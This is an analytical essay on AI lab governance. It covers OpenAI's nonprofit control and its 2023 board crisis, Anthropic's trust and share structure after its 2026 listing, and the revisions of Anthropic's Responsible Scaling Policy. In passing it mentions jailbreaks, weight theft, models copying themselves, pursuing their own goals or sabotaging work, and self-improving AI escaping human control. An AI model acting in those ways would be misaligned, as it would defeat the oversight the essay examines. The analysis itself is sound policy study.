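Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors and owed loyalty to the mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the nonprofit, and their oversight mattered a great deal in 2025.

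In 2018 OpenAI published a charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, wrote most of it, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In the charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

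This promise addressed the race directly, since it would remove one competitor when cutting corners is most tempting. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and no rival had a contract it could enforce. OpenAI still competes with every other frontier lab. A company that has raised billions from investors would find it very hard to conclude that its main competitor deserved its help.

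OpenAI started raising that money in 2019, after its directors realised that donations would not pay for their plans. They moved the staff and the business into a new for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, according to teaching slides on AI and corporate law by Gadinis (2026), and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

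On paper, OpenAI was about as well protected from its investors as a company can be. It told them that they might lose everything and should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors ran the for-profit company and had no duty to make money for anyone. Independent directors could not hold a financial interest in the company. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion for 49 percent of it, but had no say in choosing the board.

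### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was chair and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work for OpenAI. At noon the board told Altman in a video call that it was dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft found out only moments before the announcement.

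Microsoft said publicly that it looked forward to working with the new leadership, while privately it pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital also pressed for his return. It had been arranging to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. The sale would have made many employees rich, and it was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

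That answer was probably a correct reading of the nonprofit's legal documents. On 19 November the board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, joined by colleagues from OpenAI. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman and now said he regretted it. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman came back as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo left the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to its meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

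Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. Without it, 700 people would have had to give up their shares and look for work separately, but the offer let them keep their colleagues and chief executive and continue the same research. The directors still had the legal right to refuse, but they would have been left in control of a company with about 70 employees while the rest built the same technology at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have given in.

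Fried and Reiter think the dismissal backfired. The directors put the investors at risk and got the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while they and several of the more safety-minded researchers left. This describes what happened fairly, but it is less clear that the dismissal caused all of it. The disagreements about safety predated the dismissal, and some of those researchers might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter say only that the events "may well have caused, or at least accelerated" the departures of Sutskever and Murati. They also allow that the directors may have acted for reasons that had little to do with safety.

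(Nor was the board trying to stop a particular model. Directors who had shown the staff evidence that a product was dangerous might have kept more of them on their side, so November 2023 is an imperfect test of what would happen in that case.)

Employees' shares could make that harder, though. Fried and Reiter cite *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) for the argument that staff who are paid in shares become especially powerful stakeholders who care more about profit than the social mission. Labs have to pay scarce researchers well, and they usually do it with shares. OpenAI's structure kept directors from having a financial interest but gave one to nearly everyone whose cooperation they needed.

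### The ice-cream precedent

Ben & Jerry's is the only other case with a long record. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board whose independent members chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". In 2021 the board announced that it would end the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because that company also sold it in the occupied territories. Customers boycotted, several American states sold their Unilever shares, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in both places, against the board's wishes.

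Fried and Reiter call this a spectacular failure. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.) But for two decades before that, the two sides had settled their conflicts privately, and the directors seem to have won at least one of them. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the board objected. A safety board might also do its best work in private, which makes it hard to judge such boards by their public fights.

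Later events at Ben & Jerry's are less encouraging for anyone relying on legal documents. When Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, the new parent company changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including those already serving. This removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, leaving only the two members the parent had appointed. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

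### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The nonprofit would keep a large block of shares but lose control of the company. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

OpenAI needed the approval of the Delaware and California attorneys general before the nonprofit could give up control. After talking to them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but that it would still remove the cap on investors' returns. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. That stake would not be enough to elect a board, so the foundation has a separate right to appoint every director.

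The attorneys general also set conditions on safety. When deciding questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

This is a strong power, but the people who hold it may be reluctant to use it. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, which Altman selected. Fried told her that the directors are no more constrained than those of 2023 were, though he doubts that the present ones will "do anything crazy". He worries that investors may one day face less agreeable directors. Somebody worried about safety would conclude from the same facts that the veto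 is weakest now, while the directors owe their seats to the chief executive. Fried also expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if the structure gets in the way of a stock-market listing.

Musk sued in 2024 to enforce the original mission, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken an agreement the three made when they founded OpenAI. He dropped that suit in June and filed a similar one in August. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them, but a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, so the suit did not undo the restructuring. The two attorneys general remain the outsiders with the clearest power to hold OpenAI to its purpose.

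These legal structures have already made a difference. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, nobody could have stopped it from carrying out its December 2024 plan. Weaker structures are easier to drop. Gadinis notes that Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada for about a year and then became a standard corporation. OpenAI's founders chose a legal form in 2015 that they could not later abandon without permission, so the foundation still has its veto. The limit on profits, which investors cared about more, is gone.

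### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders chose a different design and set the company up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. In practice, that form mainly makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told TIME that this gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue if the board neglected its purpose.

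Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help determine who sits on its board. Its five trustees hold no shares in the company and choose their own successors, whom Anthropic's executives cannot veto. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. This power initially covered one of the five board seats and was due to cover three by November 2024. The trustees also receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company.

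The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, who left in 2024 before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute. Others came from global health, development and national security. In 2026 the trust added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. This matters because a trustee deciding whether a model was too dangerous would mostly depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the evidence.

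Anthropic also included what it calls a failsafe, which allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to end the trust's power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the company had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried agrees that the failsafe limits the trustees but considers it an advantage. He told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in the direction they prefer without going too far, which makes a crisis like OpenAI's less likely. Both can be right, since the failsafe makes the trust safer for investors by making it least useful when the stakes are highest. A safety decision that cost investors an enormous amount would be the most likely to unite them against the trustees.

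### Who holds the votes since the listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The prospectus it had filed in October describes five classes of stock:

- Class A is what the public bought. Each share has one vote.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds it.
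- Class T belongs to the trust, which elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- Class N is mainly for business partners such as Google and Amazon and generally has no vote.
- Class E gives other employees a vote on a few special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

The trust therefore chooses most of the board, and the founders' special share decides the election of the other directors. Each founder also owns ordinary shares that carry another 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express. If all seven founders vote together, their ordinary shares and the special share give them about 61 percent, so public investors can't outvote them in a general vote.

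Each member of the founders' company has one vote and decisions go by majority, so any four of the seven can direct the 50.1 percent, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could do it. The founders lose this control only after the number of them in the company has been below three for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and the Class F and Class E shares disappear when it ends. The founders' special vote would therefore last almost a year and a half after the fifth founder left. Once it ended, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

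The trust's power has no end date, but the rules leave room to amend it, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If so, the failsafe that in 2023 looked like a way for outside investors to protect their money from the trustees can now be used by the people who run and staff the company. The same kind of coalition defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to resign, but at Anthropic it could use votes instead.

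Tying employees' votes to their charitable pledges is a sensible precaution because it gives more influence to staff who stand to keep less of the money. But those staff may still trust their chief executive more than they trust five trustees they rarely meet.

### Who could stop a profitable but dangerous model?

| Who could act | How | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Order the company not to release the model, or replace the chief executive | Staff and investors could side with the chief executive again |
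| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Halt the release | Most of the foundation's directors also help to run the company |
| Anthropic's board | Order the company not to release the model, or replace the chief executive | The founders' own influence over colleagues and staff |
| Anthropic's trust | Replace a majority of the directors, who could then act | It takes time, and founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |
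| Either company's executives | Decide not to release the model | They would lose sales and perhaps their lead |

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, NDTV Profit notes. If its trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic would launch a dangerous model on Friday, they would first have to persuade the directors they had already elected. If that failed, they would have to find and install replacements, who would then have to order the launch stopped. OpenAI's safety committee has much more direct power because it can refuse to allow a launch. But Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company's management than the directors of OpenAI's foundation are.

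Neither the foundation nor the trust is publicly known to have blocked a model. In July 2026, Gadinis described both arrangements as untested. They may have influenced decisions in private, as the Ben & Jerry's directors seem to have done for years, but outsiders can't credit them for it. The trust was already in place when Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026. The trustees either accepted the change or failed to prevent it, which counts mildly against the trust.

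Anthropic's executives have held back models that would probably have earned more if sold to everyone. In a reply to a critic that thezvi reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it offered them only to selected partners for defensive work. By his own estimate, Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months by waiting.

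The public benefit form may have made that decision easier to defend, but it probably wasn't necessary. Directors of ordinary companies can also delay a product if they believe a disaster would hurt the business in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. The main reason for the delay seems to have been that the people in charge wanted to wait.

### The case for founder control, and the case against

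If executives' intentions matter most, it makes sense to keep well-meaning executives in power. Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If a public company skips a launch, its share price will probably fall, and an activist investor might then campaign for new management, but such a campaign would fail at Anthropic. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which they can do without losing control because the special share's votes are separate from those shares.

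The objection is that the same votes protect the founders when they are wrong, and shareholders are sometimes more cautious than founders. The Straits Times reports that Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes, spent years resisting shareholders who wanted to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Founder control blocked a demand for more care in that case. It preserves whatever the founders want, even if they change their minds after ten years of competing.

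The founders' financial interests also remain large. Counting options, each kept about 240 million shares after the listing, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Giving away 80 percent would leave each with about $4 billion. Amodei may well care more about safety than about the difference between $4 billion and $5 billion. But the trustees were supposed to be the people with no financial stake, and the founders may now be able to overrule them with the employees' help.

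Other checks on the founders are modest. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent committee on nominations and governance. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. The board also has a committee on safety and risk, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. It helps that neither is a founder, but they didn't make their careers in AI.

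The founders' votes can't protect them from competitors, either. Shareholders are only one source of the pressure to move fast, and Anthropic must pay for its long-term computing contracts whoever controls the board. thezvi notes that the company's prospectus describes its core plan as using its models to build better ones, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. Because of this competition, Fried and Reiter expect little benefit to society from mission guardians at only one or two firms.

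Few other founders have copied these structures. Gioino reports that when Sutskever and Murati started their own AI companies after leaving OpenAI, neither gave outsiders the power to overrule investors. Both had seen from the inside how such an arrangement could fail, and they had to raise money from investors who had seen it too. Toner and McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, concluded in a 2024 article that "even with the best of intentions", self-regulation would be unenforceable without government oversight.

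## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal

In September 2023, Anthropic made its best-known safety promise, to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety framework any company published. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. By its own account, it had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up with careless rivals.

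### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy that Anthropic (2023) published dealt with catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that an AI model directly caused. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs:

- ASL-1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program.
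- ASL-2 was for the models of the day, including Claude 2. They might give some information about bioweapons, but too unreliably to be useful.
- ASL-3 was for models that made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act alone.
- ASL-4 had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write one before it trained an ASL-3 model.

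Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, meant mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights, had to work before Anthropic trained a model at that level. At ASL-3, criminals and terrorists had to be unlikely to steal the weights, and stealing them had to be expensive for a foreign government. Deployment measures had to work before anybody used the model. At ASL-3, this meant that leading experts who spent dozens of hours on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model could not get it.

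Anthropic promised to test for the next level's abilities every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better methods as well as more computing. Because a model could become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic aimed for tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would arise. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the test should give a warning from 10 units upwards. If Anthropic tests at 9 units and finds nothing, it tests again at 36, where the test should give a warning well before the model reaches 60.

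If a test raised the alarm and the containment measures for the next level were ready, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic had to stop training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training could resume only once the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company had to lock down the weights, and its senior executives had to consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

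### Why an "if-then" promise seemed stronger

Outsiders can check an if-then promise by asking whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards exist, whereas a company can promise to take safety seriously for years without anyone being able to show that it has broken its word. The company also commits early, when agreeing to stop is easy because stopping is still a remote possibility. People can support such a promise without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help make a bioweapon gives up nothing by agreeing to stop if it does. An Anthropic researcher made a similar case in *RSPs are pauses done right*, soon after the policy came out, complaining that campaigners for a general pause had no coherent policy to offer, while these policies were concrete.

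The idea came from ARC Evals, now called METR. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop it and pitch it to companies in 2023, and later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes three goals: companies would hurry to build safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a public standard, governments could later turn tested practices into law, and people would come to agree more about the risks. He writes that a voluntary pause without regulation was never a major part of the hope. Another early advocate, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, did list a higher chance of a pause among the benefits, but warned that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

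In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### What the policy changed

Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies with such frameworks, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them. This is among the best evidence for a race to the top. But METR was pitching the idea to companies, and the British government was asking for such policies by the autumn of 2023, so other labs would probably have published something eventually. Anthropic's example seems to have led them to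 publish sooner and given them a model to copy.

The policy also changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company switched on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer show convincingly that the model wouldn't help someone with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It used classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It also limited how fast data could leave its network, which makes a model's weights harder to steal because the file is so large.

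Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) without something like the RSP. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and with cloud companies that sold the same models. Many of these people had other priorities, but they knew that the company had publicly committed itself to the goal. Karnofsky saw this from the inside, and he is more than a cheerleader, since he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort and worries that the focus on protecting weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security. (He is also married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so he has a large financial interest in its success.)

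So the policy helped Anthropic do something that cost money and annoyed customers. It did not have to stop training to do it.

### The promise it dropped in 2025

When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, critics pointed out that it had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 first. The company had dropped that promise less than two months earlier, on 31 March 2025. It explained in the policy's change log that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the web page where Anthropic (2026) summarises its updates for the public describes that day's changes as minor, and mentions the new promise but not the old one.

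Anthropic had done part of the work. The March version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a government with moderate resources to develop weapons, and it split the threshold for automated AI research in two. But the company did not work out in any detail which safeguards ASL-4 would require, and in 2026 it still called the higher levels "largely undefined". Writing a definition would have been difficult, but a far smaller burden than a long pause. If the company gave up this promise just before it had to keep it, people had reason to doubt that it would keep its promise to pause.

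On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to them. Anthropic argued that few people could steal the weights this way, and that terrorists were more likely to get help through a jailbreak. Karnofsky writes that some people had believed the standard covered these insiders, and that meeting such a standard in the time available would have been unrealistic. The argument about terrorists is reasonable, but Anthropic lowered the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

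By the end of May 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy seven times:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; a threshold for AI research; a wider exception for when rivals lack safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level in advance; new thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Weaker security requirement for insiders |
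| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more promise to pause alone; roadmap and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

Some of the changes in version 2.0 followed small lapses that Anthropic itself disclosed, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. Anthropic concluded that the three-month schedule was leading to rushed tests. That is plausible, but a company that gives itself more time after missing a deadline will face some suspicion.

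### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One recommendation covers models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic says any developer with such a model should make a strong argument that nobody, including hackers working for the most powerful states, can use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. For its own part, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, central records of its AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It will try to persuade the industry to adopt the stricter recommendations, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. It also promises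 to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

In place of the pause, Anthropic took on new duties to publish:

- The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company considers ambitious but achievable. They are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress. It says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it.
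- A Risk Report comes out every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal ones that add significant risk, and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify the danger. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too.
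- For an outside review, experts with no financial interest in Anthropic read a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and publish their opinion. Anthropic must arrange one only if a model reaches the research threshold described above and the public report leaves out important information. It said it was already running pilots.

An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the promise to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model at the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it cannot make that argument but has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can. Leads at the frontier are short, so Anthropic may never have one clear enough to trigger the first commitment, and a single careless rival releases it from the second. Anthropic has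 therefore not promised to delay in a close race with one reckless competitor. Karnofsky describes the appendix as mainly a signal of the company's intentions.

Version 3.0 also removed a requirement that was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had addressed the risk of that model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one for speeding up research. It had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so in this case the public got much of the information anyway.

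### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This corresponds to the outcome in the two-lab example where the careful lab gets 3 and its fast rival gets 10.

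Karnofsky, who defends the removal, thinks a lone pause could even make regulation less likely, because the public evidence of danger is so unclear. Nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it could not show whether the risk they guarded against was low or high. He expects that if a company stopped work on evidence like that, people would think it deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leader of a race is in the best position to propose that everybody stop.

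Karnofsky's most persuasive point is that the promise put pressure on the people testing the models. Staff generally understood that the next level would require protection against state-backed hackers, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without a pause, possibly of several years. Everyone therefore knew the consequences of declaring that a model had crossed the line. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. If the promise was biasing the tests, it was doing real harm. But the problem also came from letting Anthropic judge its own models, and giving independent testers the final say might have reduced the pressure without removing the promise.

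In 2023, the people who designed these policies had already foreseen the danger of pausing alone. METR's first post on the idea discussed what would happen if careful developers slowed down and others rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if it had tried every other way to prevent the danger and told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic chose a much narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. It added in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not make its own dangerous model acceptable.

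Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. From then on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. For its last sixteen months, the promise to pause therefore depended on what rivals did.

Many people understood it differently. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company's hands. Another says that people chose their careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the wrong impression, but says he has seen few details of who promised what to whom. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Three months after he started, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still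 described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, treats trust as the central issue in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A defender in the LessWrong thread answers that these policies were always meant to lead to regulation, and that it makes sense to focus on transparency now that such regulation looks very unlikely. That is a good reason to change strategy, but it doesn't help anyone who joined or supported the company because of the old promise. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a weaker commitment is worse. That would be reasonable for an internal plan, but other people are supposed to be able to rely on a promise, and they can't if the company reconsiders it whenever it learns something new.

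Anthropic's argument could also justify dropping too many safeguards. Almost any safeguard that slows a company down helps less careful rivals, and every lab can believe it is the careful one. If they all reason this way, none will stop. The argument should therefore apply only to measures burdensome enough to make a company lose its place at the frontier. Williams and Freund suggest some measures that wouldn't do this, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before each release of a very capable model. Anthropic could have promised these unconditionally. The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic removed its promise to define ASL-4, since defining it required no long pause.

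No frontier lab has stopped training for long while its rivals continued, so it is hard to say whether a lone pause would do harm. The evidence of harm would be strong if rivals maintained or increased their pace, customers and researchers moved to labs with weaker safeguards, and governments did nothing. The closest case is Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models. Rivals gained ground, as the argument against pausing alone predicts, but Anthropic stayed at the frontier and still attracted investors. A delay of a few months in releasing existing models is weak evidence about the effects of a years-long pause in training.

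Karnofsky's case against pausing is strongest for a pause of several years to build defences that may be impossible without government help. It is much weaker for a two-month pause to finish a safeguard that is nearly ready, yet Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in either case. Anthropic could have kept a limited version, such as a promise to pause for up to three months and publish its evidence. Karnofsky would probably object that nobody can say in advance when even a short pause would help. Even without such a promise, Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

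### GovAI's verdict and what rivals did

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it were honest about that. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models that the company uses only internally.

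Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic probably won't cause one by admitting to a high risk in a Risk Report and defending the release anyway. A pause could also have shown governments that the company meant its warnings. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

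They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more open. By July 2026, three rivals had weakened their pledges to pause, but they may not have been following Anthropic. They also published fuller frameworks over the same period. Anthropic's new reports did not put it clearly ahead of its rivals. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a more varied group of outside testers.

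### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same, even though the company itself warns that this could concentrate power and escape human control. The signatories say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

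At least 80 prominent people had signed the statement by the time it appeared, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and there were soon more than 1,000 signatories. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the leaders of groups that campaign for a pause in AI development. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. These people can't all want Anthropic to do the same thing, so the list is better evidence that many kinds of people distrust the company than that they agree on a remedy.

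The record clearly supports the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges. The word "quietly" is unfair as a description of version 3.0, which the company announced and Karnofsky defended at length, but it applies to the promise that Anthropic dropped in March 2025.

There is also good evidence that Anthropic is pursuing self-improving AI and presenting this to investors as an advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that by September Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the company's code. People still direct that work, so this isn't yet the fully automatic cycle that the signatories fear most. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86*, the organisers say that Anthropic has advanced self-improvement more aggressively than any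 other company. This claim is harder to establish, because rivals are trying to do the same and outsiders see little of their internal work.

The evidence for the lobbying charge is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, but Anthropic also publicly supported transparency laws in both states. Anthropic's reputation helps it recruit, as Amodei himself says. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argues that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while it weakens its earlier commitments, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026).

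Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends on what it is compared with. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after their institute's index ranked Anthropic first. Signing was compatible with that ranking, because even the best grades in the index were low.

The organisers also say that researchers hesitate to criticise Anthropic because its leaders fund nearly all of the AI safety field. "Nearly all" may be an exaggeration, but the concern matters because the policy relies on embarrassment to keep the company to its goals. Karnofsky has a related concern about outside reviews, because many of the nonprofits that could do them might hope for donations from Anthropic's employees. The founders' pledges to give away most of their shares could make independent critics harder to find.

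Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The next day, in a message about the listing that did not directly answer the statement, Amodei wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not name a threshold at which Anthropic would stop or the safeguards it would need before continuing, both of which the company had named in 2023.

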